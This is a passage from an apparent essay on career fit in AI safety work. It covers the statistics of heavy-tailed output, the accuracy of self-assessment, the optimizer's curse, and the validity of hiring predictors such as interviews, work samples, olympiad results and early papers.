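Ibrahim and Zaki looked for the same pattern in software. Using public GitHub records, they measured each project's impact by how many other software packages came to depend on it. Their main analysis covered about 14,000 people with at least five projects each, and they repeated it on a similar group they had set aside. In both groups, a stable personal factor explained about 25% of the variance in impact. The timing of each person's biggest success was close to random.

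Success also tended to follow success for a while and then fade, a pattern Ibrahim and Zaki call momentum. They are much less sure how much of the persistence comes from momentum and how much from the stable factor. They attributed 18% to the stable factor in their main analysis, but 35% or 100% when they excluded a period with interpolated data. They also warn against treating the stable factor as ability, since it includes visibility and position on the site. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that their factor, too, could partly reflect an author's education or institution.

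A stable factor that explains 25% of the variance has a correlation of 0.5 with the result, because the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation. For the physicists' papers, the correlation is about 0.43. These figures apply only if we know a person's stable factor perfectly, which nobody does at the start of a career. But they are for one project or paper, and a long run of work is easier to predict because the luck averages out. So 0.5 seems a reasonable round number for testing claims about careers, though perhaps a high one for a newcomer.

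### From past spread to foreseeable spread

Suppose output in a job is lognormal. Then a person's output satisfies

log output = *m* + *s* × *Z*,

where *m* is the median person's log output and *Z* is the number of standard deviations by which this person is above or below the middle. Someone at the 80th percentile has a *Z* of 0.84 and someone at the 95th has a *Z* of 1.64, a difference of 0.80. The second person's output is therefore larger by a factor of

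exp(0.80 × *s*),

which is 2.2 when *s* is 1. Between the 80th and 90th percentiles the difference in *Z* is 0.44, which gives a factor of 1.6.

These ranks come from looking back at what people produced. Looking forward, a person has only a predictor *X*, such as a test score, measured in standard deviations from its own average. If both quantities follow bell curves and *X* has a correlation of *r* with *Z*, then

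*Z* = *r* × *X* + √(1 − *r*²) × *E*,

where *E* stands for everything the predictor misses, including luck. Substituting this into the first equation and averaging over *E* gives

expected output = exp(*m* + *r* × *s* × *X*) × exp((1 − *r*²) × *s*² / 2).

The last factor is the same for everyone, so it cancels when two people are compared. Someone at the 95th percentile of the predictor can therefore expect more output than someone at the 80th by a factor of

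exp(0.80 × *r* × *s*),

which is 1.5 when *r* is 0.5 and *s* is 1.

The forecasts are also lognormal, but their log standard deviation is *r* × *s* instead of *s*. This product is the foreseeable spread. When *s* is 1, the top tenth of people turn out to have produced 39% of the total. If *r* is 0.5, the tenth with the best forecasts can expect to produce only 22% of it.

The derivation assumes that each step up in the predictor multiplies output. Daniel and Todd point out that this may not be true even when the predictor works and the results have a heavy tail. If people buy different numbers of lottery tickets, the number bought predicts winnings, but expected winnings are only as unequal as the numbers of tickets. If output were intelligence multiplied by unpredictable luck, and intelligence were distributed like IQ scores, someone at the 95th percentile of intelligence could expect only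 11% more output than someone at the 80th, however unequal the actual results were.

Daniel and Todd still guess that foreseeable differences are heavy-tailed in many complex jobs, because a good predictor may reflect several of the abilities that multiply together. They say this guess relies more on general impressions than on the evidence they reviewed, and that the review made them a little less confident in it.

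### Does moving up the ranking multiply output?

80,000 Hours concludes from the review that, in fields such as scientific research, going from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could make a person's expected output "several times higher", so a small improvement in relative fit could justify changing paths. The formulas make it possible to check this for fields where Daniel and Todd or *The Potential for an Innovation Winter* reports the spread of output.

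| Output | *s* | 80th to 90th, looking back | 80th to 95th, looking back | 80th to 95th, forecast with *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers over a scientist's career | 0.57 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Citations over a scientist's career | 0.87 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Research funding at Boston University | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Start-up equity | 3.2 | 4.0 | 13 | 3.6 |

The last row uses the *s* that would give the top 1% of founders 80% of the equity. This value is very rough, because about three-quarters of founders end up with nothing, which a lognormal can't reproduce.

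For research, the claim looks too strong. Even in hindsight, someone at the 95th percentile of career citations has only twice as many as someone at the 80th. If people are ranked instead by a forecast that has a correlation of 0.5 with output, the person at the 95th percentile can be expected to produce only about 40% more. For the same gap in forecast rank to triple expected output, *s* (the standard deviation of log output) would have to be about 2.7, so that each standard deviation multiplied output by 15.

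The claim still fails if a power law replaces the lognormal. Daniel and Todd use a power law to describe scientists with above-average citations in *Nature*. In that group, measured in hindsight, the 95th percentile is about 2.7 times the 80th. The enormous differences in such groups appear mostly above the 95th percentile.

80,000 Hours could reply that the figures for scientists leave out everyone who gave up early, so output must vary more among all the people who might try research, including those who would never publish. This is a good point. It matters most to someone who doubts they would last in research, and less to someone choosing between a path where they would be at the 80th percentile and one where they would be at the 95th, since both ranks are well above the people who drop out.

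A gain of 40% or 50% in expected output is still well worth having, because it adds the work of nearly half a person throughout the career. But it would rarely justify moving to a role that matters half as much.

### Research, engineering and operations

All these figures come from other occupations, of which research is the closest match, so applying them to AI safety takes some guesswork. Papers and citations are poor measures of how much a piece of work reduces risk. A single result that changed how companies train their models could be worth more than a thousand ordinary papers, which suggests a larger *s* for AI safety research than for citations. But such rare successes also depend heavily on timing and on who happens to notice them, which suggests a smaller *r*. The foreseeable spread is the product of *s* and *r*, so it could be larger or smaller than in academic science.

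Engineers often hear that the best programmers are ten times as productive as others. Daniel and Todd think some are, but note that Netflix gave no source for its version of the claim. A tenfold difference needn't mean that fit is overwhelmingly important. If the difference is between the 95th and 5th percentiles, *s* is only 0.7. Moving from the 80th to the 95th percentile of a forecast with a correlation of 0.5 would then raise expected output by about a third.

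AI coding tools might have changed this by helping weaker programmers catch up or strong ones pull further ahead. Ibrahim and Zaki compared the same people before and after ChatGPT's release and detected no change in how much of their success came from the stable factor. Their estimate was imprecise because the main comparison covered only 421 people. Their data also end in September 2025, so we can't tell from this study what effect newer tools have had.

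Operations is probably closer to the ordinary jobs in the 1990 meta-analysis. In a moderately complex job, a worker at the 95th percentile produces about 20% more than one at the 80th, and a forecast with a correlation of 0.5 reduces the expected gap to 11%. That seems right for payroll, but designing a hiring process is more complex. The meta-analysis found that relative output varies about 1.5 times as much in highly complex jobs, such as medicine, as in moderately complex ones. The evidence is even thinner for policy, because the closest data in these studies are O'Boyle and Aguinis's on politicians, and winning votes isn't much like policy work such as drafting a memo.

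The same mathematics gives a rough check on the fit multipliers that people write down when they compare roles. Dividing expected output by the average for everyone in the job gives

foreseeable fit = exp(*r* × *s* × *X* − *r*² × *s*² / 2).

With an *s* of 1 and an *r* of 0.5, fit is 0.39 at the 5th percentile of forecasts, 0.88 at the median, and 2.0 at the 95th percentile. In an ordinary job of moderate complexity, fit at the 5th and 95th percentiles is only about 0.74 and 1.26. The policy analyst in the earlier worked example had a fit of 2. Even if output in policy is as unequal as this, the analyst would need a better forecast than 95% of the people likely to take the job. A fit of 4 would require a forecast about three standard deviations above average, which roughly one person in 800 would have.

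## How accurately people judge their own abilities

In the last section, a fit of 2 for policy work required a better forecast than 95% of likely candidates have. People considering a new kind of work often have little to base a forecast on except their opinion of their own abilities. How far they can trust that opinion depends on how closely self-ratings correlate with performance.

### How closely self-ratings match performance

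*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses comparing people's self-ratings with their performance in areas such as schoolwork, sport and medicine. The average correlation was 0.29, so self-ratings accounted for only about 8% of the variance in performance. The lowest correlation was 0.09, for nonverbal skills such as telling whether someone is lying, and the highest was 0.63, for competence in a language. The six meta-analyses on skills at work had an average correlation of 0.26.

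Newer research has found almost the same result. Patzl (2021), in *You (don't) know best what you can do*, found a correlation of 0.31 between people's estimates of their intelligence and their test scores. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024), a later version of that project, found a correlation of 0.30, with an average of 0.32 across nearly 5,000 ways of running the analysis. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, a meta-analysis that includes physical tasks, also found 0.32. Some of these reviews share studies, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks.

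Accuracy seems to depend on feedback. People who speak a language badly find out when nobody understands them, but people rarely learn whether someone they took for a liar was lying. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, people judged their numerical ability more accurately than any other mental ability, perhaps because mistakes in everyday sums, such as splitting a restaurant bill, quickly become obvious.

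Zell and Krizan also compared the conditions under which people rated themselves:

| Comparison | Correlation in the easier case | Correlation in the harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Specific or general question about ability | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Objective or subjective measure of performance | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Familiar or unfamiliar task | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Simple or highly complex task | 0.32 | 0.20 |

The last two rows are shaky because each relies on only two meta-analyses, and the two for simple tasks gave correlations of 0.10 and 0.53. The first row rests on more evidence and is easy to act on. For example, "Could I find the bug in this training script?" is a better question than "Am I good at engineering?" Surprisingly, people rated themselves only slightly more accurately after doing a task (a correlation of 0.29) than before (0.27).

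None of this research is about AI safety workers. AI safety research is complex, unfamiliar to most newcomers and hard to score objectively, so a correlation of about 0.2 between self-rated and actual ability seems a reasonable guess for it. Engineers probably judge themselves more accurately, because code often fails in obvious ways. Policy work and management depend partly on reading other people, which is close to the skill that people judged least accurately in themselves.

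The correlations are low partly because measures of performance, such as a supervisor's opinion, are noisy. Even people who knew their own abilities perfectly wouldn't match them exactly. In the ten meta-analyses that reported results with and without a correction for measurement error, the correction raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.35.

### Turning a self-rating into a forecast

Suppose someone rates their research ability at the 98th percentile, which is 2.05 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.29, the best forecast of their actual position is

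0.29 × 2.05 = 0.60 standard deviations above average,

or about the 72nd percentile. The uncertainty around this forecast is very wide. There is an 80% chance that the person is somewhere between the 26th and 97th percentiles, a 27% chance that they are below average, and only about a 6% chance that they are really in the top 2%.

The forecast changes a lot with the correlation:

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Expected percentile | Chance of being below average |
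|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | Nonverbal skills | 57th | 43% |
| 0.20 | Highly complex tasks | 66th | 34% |
| 0.29 | Average of all 22 meta-analyses | 72nd | 27% |
| 0.63 | Competence in a language | 90th | 5% |

These figures are based on three assumptions: ratings and performance both follow bell curves, the person compares themselves with the same group throughout, and nothing else is known about them. Someone with three good papers or a string of failed projects has better evidence than a self-rating. The next section covers the value of such track records, other people's judgements and work tests.

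The difference affects the multiplier a person uses when comparing roles. If each standard deviation of ability multiplies output by 2.7, roughly the spread in scientific research, a worker truly at the 98th percentile produces 4.7 times the average. Someone whose only evidence is a self-rating at that level should use a multiplier of about 1.7.

The calculation also assumes that this person's self-rating of "98th percentile" is higher than the ratings 98% of people give themselves. This assumption often fails, because most people rate themselves generously.

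### Feeling above average

Most people tend to consider themselves better than their average peer, which is called the better-than-average effect. Among about a million students who took the SAT, an American university entrance test, 70% rated themselves above average at leadership and 85% at getting along with others. At the University of Nebraska, 94% of the academic staff thought they were above-average teachers.

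Overrating oneself is a separate problem from a low correlation between self-ratings and performance. If everyone overrated themselves by the same amount, the correlation would be unaffected and the ratings would be easy to correct.

*The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) pooled 291 samples with more than 950,000 people. On average, people rated themselves 0.78 standard deviations above either the middle of the scale or the rating they gave the average person. The effect was larger for personality traits (0.89) than for abilities (0.51). People seem to believe they are better than average rather than merely boasting, since they will bet money on it.

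In the worked example, suppose the typical self-rating is 0.51 standard deviations too high and self-ratings are as spread out as real ability. Someone who claims the 98th percentile is then only 1.54 standard deviations above the typical self-rating, and the forecast drops from the 72nd percentile to the 67th.

The figure for abilities may be too high. Under Zell and colleagues' harshest assumption about unpublished results, it fell from 0.51 to 0.09. Some people who think they are above average are right, and more than half of a group can be above average if a few members are very bad. But in heavy-tailed occupations such as research, most people are below average, so if a group of researchers all think they are above average, more of them must be wrong than in a group of drivers who all think the same.

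The effect reverses for tasks that people find hard. In seven studies that asked about both easy and hard abilities, people placed themselves 1.10 standard deviations too high on the easy ones and 0.52 too low on the hard ones, such as juggling or computer programming. The usual explanation is that people think about how well they do the task and forget that everyone else finds it easy or hard too. If this applies to AI safety, newcomers may underrate themselves at mathematics and programming and overrate themselves at organising events. But this evidence comes from only seven studies, none of which asked people to choose a career.

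### The Dunning-Kruger effect

Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued in 1999 that people who are bad at a task also lack the skill to notice it. A weak programmer, for example, can't see what is wrong with their own code. The meta-analysis *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance* reports the pattern they described. The lowest quarter of performers overestimated their rank by an average of 37 percentile points, and the highest quarter underestimated theirs by 20.

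Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller objected in 2002 that regression towards the mean and a general tendency to overrate oneself would produce the same pattern. To see how much of the pattern these would explain, suppose that nobody is biased, but everyone judges themselves equally badly, with a correlation of 0.32 between estimated and actual rank. People in the lowest quarter, who are at about the 13th percentile on average, would place themselves at about the 39th, an overestimate of 26 points. The highest quarter would underestimate themselves by the same amount. If everyone also rated themselves 9 points higher, the lowest quarter would overestimate themselves by 35 points and the highest would underestimate themselves by 17. Both errors are within three points of the reported figures.

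So the famous pattern is almost exactly what we would see if incompetence had no special effect on self-knowledge. Kruger and Dunning could still be right, but better evidence for their explanation would be a looser relationship between guesses and scores among weak performers than among strong ones. The meta-analysis attributes the errors partly to people's skill at monitoring their own thinking, because accuracy varied with the task and with when people made their estimates, but ordinary noise could vary in those ways too.

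People also cannot use the effect to correct their estimates of their own ability, because they would first need to know which quarter they were in to tell whether to adjust up or down.

### Underestimating yourself

Pauline Clance and Suzanne Imes described the impostor phenomenon in 1978. People who have it have succeeded by ordinary standards but privately believe they have fooled everyone and will eventually be found out. It seems likely to be common in a small field where newcomers meet famous researchers early, but this is a guess.

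The regression calculation also applies to low self-ratings. Someone who rates themselves at the 10th percentile should expect to be near the 36th, and has about a 35% chance of being above average. Self-doubt is therefore weak evidence of low ability, but it isn't evidence of hidden talent. People who feel like impostors need the same outside evidence of their ability as anyone else.

Some groups may need a different correction. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* cites research in which women estimated their IQ at more than six points below their scores. A woman who scored 115, at the 84th percentile, might guess 109, at about the 73rd. The correlation between estimates and scores was no lower for women, which suggests that they rank themselves about as accurately as men do but start from a lower point. However, Zell and colleagues found no difference between men and women in the better-than-average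 effect, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule that women should adjust upwards. They did find a smaller effect among East Asians than among European Americans (0.40 against 0.98 in studies that included both).

Employers correct overconfidence more often than underconfidence, because people who overrate themselves apply for jobs and get rejected, while people who underrate themselves may never apply. Zell and Krizan cite studies of both mistakes, including one on anxiety about mathematics and scientific careers among able female students.

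People with unusually able friends are more likely to underestimate their own abilities. Zell and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people who wanted to judge themselves more often chose to compare themselves with a better performer than with a worse one. Suppose someone is one standard deviation above the average programmer, at the 84th percentile, but their friends average 1.5 standard deviations above it with a spread of 0.7. This person is only at about the 24th percentile among those friends and could easily conclude that they are bad at programming.

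Someone judging their personal fit may be right to compare themselves with their friends. If they are all fellows on the same research programme, they may well apply for the same research posts. The same person could also apply to run the computing systems of a small policy institute, where the other applicants might be much closer to average at programming. That person would then be a much better fit with the same programming ability.

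### Present skill and future excellence

Most of the research so far compares self-ratings with a test or a supervisor's opinion from around the same time. A student deciding whether to spend ten years on research wants to know how good they will become, which is a harder question.

There is little direct evidence. Zell and Krizan's synthesis includes Huang's 2011 meta-analysis of studies that followed students over time. In that meta-analysis, the correlation between students' opinion of their academic ability and their achievement was 0.24, slightly below the synthesis's overall average. But school achievement is very different from exceptional research, and part of the correlation probably arises because students with good marks think well of themselves and keep getting good marks. Zell and Krizan left out analyses that controlled for earlier performance, so their average can't show how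 much a self-rating improves a prediction based on a person's record.

A rough calculation suggests how weak a long-range forecast might be. Suppose that self-ratings have a correlation of 0.29 with present skill, and that present skill has a correlation of 0.5 with later output. If self-ratings reveal something about the future only through present skill, their correlation with later output is

0.29 × 0.5 = 0.145.

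Someone who rates themselves at the 98th percentile should expect to end up near the 62nd. Even if a perfect measure of present skill placed them at the 98th percentile, they would only be expected to end up near the 85th.

People might do better than this, because they know things that a test of present skill misses, such as how hard they intend to work. But they might also do worse, because psychologists have found that people think good outcomes are more likely to happen to them than to others. Zell and colleagues treat this optimism about the future as distinct from overrating one's present abilities, so someone can make both errors by overrating their current skill and also expecting unusually fast progress.

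### Judging one's own work with AI tools

AI tools make self-assessment harder because a person has to separate their own contribution from the tool's. The best-known evidence is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

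Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even further off. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

The measured times came from the programmers' own reports of how long each task took. The programmers could apparently track single tasks and still be wrong about the overall pattern, which suggests that a simple log would be more reliable than a general impression. But they were judging a tool, so they weren't necessarily wrong about their own programming ability. With only 16 people, the size of the slowdown was also uncertain, with a 95% range from 2% to 39%.

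*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that did not find a slowdown. It began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning group and 4% less for the newcomers, although the uncertainty range for each estimate included zero. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the results probably understate how much it helped. METR thinks AI was likely speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

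The finding about misjudgement therefore still lacks a good modern test. METR (2026) also surveyed technical workers (349, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*). The typical respondent said AI made them three times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had the earlier experiment in mind. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the original trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial involved different people doing different work, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the difference is a reason to doubt the larger figures.

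A person who tries out an unfamiliar role with AI help may also misjudge their ability to do it. The O'Reilly article describes a study by Harvard Business School researchers in which 78 workers used AI for tasks outside their expertise. AI helped everybody about equally with brainstorming, but people from distant fields did 13% worse than the specialists at carrying out the work. Someone who produces an impressive research plan with an AI system may therefore have learned little about whether they could do the research.

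### Why the best-looking role disappoints

Even someone without vanity will tend to overestimate how well they will do in the role they choose. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose a person would do equally well in research, policy and operations, but estimates their performance in each with an independent, normally distributed error. Each estimate is right on average. But the person picks the role with the highest estimate, which is the one with the most favorable error. On average, they will overestimate their performance in that role by about 0.85 of the error's standard deviation.

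Considering more roles makes this worse. The expected error is 0.56 with two equally good options and 1.54 with ten.

Choosing the role with the highest estimate is still sensible when the person would really perform better in some roles than in others. If true performance across the three roles varies as much as the errors in the estimates do, the chosen role will on average be 0.60 standard deviations better than a random one, half the 1.20 that the person expects.

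The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average before comparing them, and to move the least reliable estimates furthest. The share of an estimate to keep is

variance in true performance / (variance in true performance + variance of the error).

Suppose an engineer with years of experience estimates that they are 1 standard deviation above average at engineering, with an error of 0.5. After reading about policy for a weekend, they estimate that they would be 1.5 standard deviations above average at it, with an error of 2. If true performance has a standard deviation of 1 in both fields, they should keep 80% of the engineering estimate and 20% of the policy estimate. The adjusted estimates are 0.8 for engineering and 0.3 for policy, so engineering now ranks higher.

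These calculations need an error for each role, and the correlation of 0.29 doesn't give one. It comes from comparing different people on the same ability, whereas someone choosing a role has to compare their own abilities with each other. A person who underestimates all their abilities could still rank them correctly.

Errors in role value matter too. In the earlier example, the policy post won by 8 to 6 because the person had a fit of 2 for policy and 0.6 for research. If they move both fits halfway towards 1, counting in ratios, the fits become about 1.4 and 0.77, and research wins by 7.7 to 5.7. But if they also move the two role values halfway towards each other in the same way, policy wins again, by 7.1 to 6.2. The result depends on whether the person's guesses about fit are less reliable than their guesses about importance. The leaders whom 80,000 Hours surveyed in 2018 disagreed by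 a factor of more than 20 about the value of filling a single job, so it would be a mistake to correct only the fits.

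## What predicts performance: early record, work tests and references

Self-ratings correlate with performance at only about 0.29, so a person choosing a role needs other evidence of how well they would do it. Employers have the same problem with applicants, and psychologists have spent decades studying which tests help.

### Measuring predictive validity

Researchers measure a test's predictive validity by correlating people's scores with their job performance, usually as rated by their supervisors. They normally adjust the correlation upwards to allow for noise in those ratings.

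Range restriction is harder to correct for. An employer can measure performance only among the people it hires, who differ less from each other than the applicants did. Suppose test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and the employer hires the top-scoring half. Among the people hired, scores vary only about 60% as much and the correlation falls to about 0.33. If the employer hires only the top tenth, it falls to about 0.23. The test still predicts performance equally well among all applicants, but the employer has no performance data for the low scorers it rejected.

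Researchers can reverse this calculation if they know how varied the applicants were. But in about 80% of studies they tested current employees, whom the employer had chosen in some other way, such as by interview. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, shows that the test scores keep at least 90% of their original spread if the interview and the test have a correlation of 0.5 or less and the employer hired more than a tenth of applicants, so there is little to correct. But earlier reviewers took large corrections from studies of applicants and applied them to every study.

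### The revised estimates

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares its revised figures with those in Schmidt and Hunter's influential 1998 summary. In the table below, the "low end" is the validity that about nine in ten settings would exceed. The last column applies the regression formula to someone at the 90th percentile of each predictor.

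| Predictor | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Low end | Expected percentile in the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 70th |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 70th |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 66th |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 65th |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 60th |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 54th |

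In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers by a fixed standard. In a work sample test, the candidate does part of the job.

The best predictors of performance are closely related to the job. This is good news for people who doubt their general talent, because they can get better at work samples and knowledge tests through study and practice. But these tests are little use for judging someone who hasn't yet learned the basics. For example, if a biologist fails a machine-learning exam before taking a course, the result shows only that they need the course.

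On average, years of experience predict almost nothing about job performance. The first year may still matter a lot, since an average over all lengths of experience could hide its effect. But a person with three years in policy has little reason to assume they would do worse than someone with ten.

No single predictor is very good, but combining several works better. Sackett and colleagues estimate that six common predictors together would have a validity of about 0.61. Someone at the 90th percentile on the combined score should expect to be at about the 78th percentile in the job, compared with about the 70th for someone at the 90th percentile on a structured interview alone.

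### The dispute over cognitive tests

The revision cut the estimate for cognitive tests from 0.51 to 0.31, which drew the strongest objections. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, complain that Sackett and colleagues assumed that current employees are nearly as varied as applicants when they could have checked. Employers dismiss some people and promote others, which narrows the range of scores further. Most of the evidence on cognitive tests comes from studies by the United States Employment Service, and Hunter's 1983 analysis of them found that scores across the whole workforce varied about 50% more than scores within a typical study, which would justify a large correction.

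In *A reply to commentaries*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues repeated Hunter's method on a newer and equally large set of the same studies, with a small adjustment for the difference between applicants and the workforce. They got 6% instead of 50%. They also cite a later analysis of the older reports, which implies about 16% after the same adjustment. By the standard formula, 16% would raise the 0.31 to only about 0.35. The critics are therefore right that some correction is missing, but it seems small.

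*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and reports an even lower corrected validity of 0.22. Ones and Viswesvaran had suspected that an early version of this work was biased, because researchers might now publish mainly studies in which a newer test outperforms the cognitive one. Sackett and colleagues added more studies, including unpublished ones from consultants, and found no sign of this bias.

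Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability*, offer an explanation for the decline. They analysed 649 correlations from four periods and found that applicants for the same occupation have become more alike, apparently because employers increasingly require degrees. Tests are less able to distinguish between applicants whom universities have already sorted.

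This probably applies strongly to AI safety, where many applicants have technical degrees from selective universities. A high test score would then do little to distinguish one applicant from another, though cognitive ability may still matter for the work. The same test would predict more for someone unsure whether they could do research at all, because they are comparing themselves with a much more varied group.

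The supervisors' ratings used to measure performance may also miss much of what matters, as Cucina and Hayes point out in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*. Sackett and colleagues accept that this is a potential problem. It is a serious one for AI safety research, because a manager can see whether someone is careful and quick but may not know for years whether their results made any AI system safer.

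### Coding tests

Among these predictors, work sample and job knowledge tests are the closest match to the coding tests given to engineers. Finding a fault in a large, unfamiliar codebase is a work sample, while a timed puzzle about sorting algorithms is more like a mixture of a knowledge test and a cognitive test. A reasonable guess for a good coding test's validity is therefore between 0.3 and 0.4, but this is based on figures from many occupations, and programming could differ.

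A short test also measures how well people perform when they try their hardest, which isn't the same as how well they usually perform. Sackett and colleagues give the example of an American army study in which an observer with a checklist watched soldiers repair a broken radio. Most people can make an effort for an hour, but engineering jobs depend more on typical performance over months, including on tasks like writing documentation and fixing dull bugs.

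AI tools may be changing what a coding test should cover. The hiring managers MATS Research interviewed said senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept it and build something that others must rewrite. If they are right, someone testing their fit for safety engineering might learn more from reviewing a large AI-written change than from writing a short function by hand.

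### Mathematical Olympiads and later research

Some of the best long-range evidence on research talent comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point, out of 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.3% more citations. The standard deviation was 11 points, and a participant who scored 11 points more than another would have about a third more publications and 60% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement better than points on easy ones.

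Much of this gap may exist because higher scorers were more likely to become mathematicians. Only about 22% of participants earned a doctorate in mathematics, and each extra point raised the chance of earning one by one percentage point. A talented participant who went into finance counts as having published nothing.

Comparing people who all have doctorates partly avoids this problem. Agarwal and Gaule found that medallists with mathematics doctorates published more and were cited more than other graduates, including those from the top ten departments. A gold medallist was also 50 times as likely as a graduate of a top-ten department to win the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. That ratio is uncertain because only about nine people in the sample won one. The prize also has an age limit of 40, which favours people who start early.

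In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2025) looked at major science prizes more broadly and reported that about 3 in 100 gold medallists from the mathematical Olympiad win one. An earlier draft (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) put the figure at one in 56. The draft also found that Olympiads in other subjects predicted the prizes much less well. Biology participants had won none, and chemistry participants only one.

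An olympiad medal is a strong signal for mathematics, but the lack of one is much less informative. Medallists won only 10% of the prizes counted in the 2025 paper. A student who never entered a competition learns almost nothing from not having a medal.

Opportunity also affects how much people publish. Agarwal and Gaule found that International Mathematical Olympiad participants from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer publications and receive 56% fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score. They suggest that weaker universities and the need to earn money sooner may be among the reasons. A grantmaker or mentor who ranks people by publications will therefore underrate some who were equally able at 18.

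How much of this carries over to AI safety depends on the work. Theoretical research resembles mathematics, so a strong Olympiad record is good evidence there. Empirical research also needs engineering skill and a sense of which experiments are worth running. Contests don't test engineering, and they don't test the choice of what to work on, because the organizers have already picked problems they know have answers.

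### What early papers predict

For people who have begun research, the obvious signal is their first few papers. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) models physicists' careers using a constant personal factor called Q. Q explains only about 18% of the variance for a single paper, but a few papers reveal much more. If luck is independent from one paper to the next, the average of a person's first three papers would correlate with their Q at a little over 0.6, and the average of their first ten at a little over 0.8.

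Sinatra and colleagues also found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any of the papers they publish, from first to last. If someone writes 50 papers, there is only a 10% chance that the most cited is among the first five. A researcher whose early papers attracted modest attention may therefore still write an important one.

Researchers disagree about what Q measures. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, built a simulation in which talent plays no role. Scientists copy many of their references from other people's papers, and they are more likely to copy a reference if its author already has many citations. Simkin ran this for 1,000 scientists with 25 papers each. In over half of the runs, at least one scientist had written three or more of the 25 most cited papers. If papers succeeded purely at random, this would happen about 0.2% of the time.

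The simulated careers looked much like the real ones, and the Q model fitted them better than a pure-luck model did. Q could only have been accumulated reputation in the simulation, which weakens the case for reading it as talent. Simkin also argues that Sinatra and colleagues miscalculated the pure-luck curve in one comparison, which made their own model look too good. With the curve corrected, the Q model still fits better, but by much less.

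Simkin's model shows that these citation patterns could arise without talent, not that talent is irrelevant. Simkin had to add self-citations to make one of the simulated patterns match, and notes that 27% of winners of the Abel Prize, another major mathematics award, appear on a list of highly cited scientists, compared with fewer than 1% of all mathematicians. Pure luck couldn't produce that difference. Sinatra told Northeastern University that Q is "not a measure of the quality of a scientist" and might reflect location or gender as well as the research.

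Whether a researcher's citations come from talent or reputation matters a lot for judging personal fit, though it hardly matters for predicting future citations. Someone whose papers get attention mainly because they work at a famous laboratory would be no better at finding flaws in a safety technique than an unknown researcher with the same skills.

### What AI safety employers rely on

In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom they hire and why. They relied most on having worked with the candidate, or on a strong reference from a colleague they trusted. They considered this much more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications.

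MATS attributes this to a shortage of supervisors. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so a bad hire uses up time that the organisation can't replace. Employers wanted someone who needs little guidance, which is hard to judge from a paper with six authors. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A reference from someone who has supervised many AI safety researchers and can compare the candidate with them is much more useful.

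Even three months of collaboration may be too short to judge a candidate. Some employers said fellowship projects often failed to show whether a person could work well independently or only under close supervision. Others would accept a shorter trial of about four weeks, because that would let them assess four or five times as many people.

One reason for caution is that the findings are impressions from interviews that one person conducted. Fewer of the interviews were about policy, where respondents put more emphasis on direct government experience and the ability to work with people who disagree. MATS also benefits if readers believe the findings, because its fellowship's mentors supply the kind of reference that employers say they want.

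The interviews show what employers trust, which may not be what predicts performance. Personnel research partly supports their view, because months of working together amount to a very long work sample, in which good and bad luck have time to average out. But structured interviews ranked highest in the revised estimates, so employers who dismiss job interviews may be thinking of casual ones.

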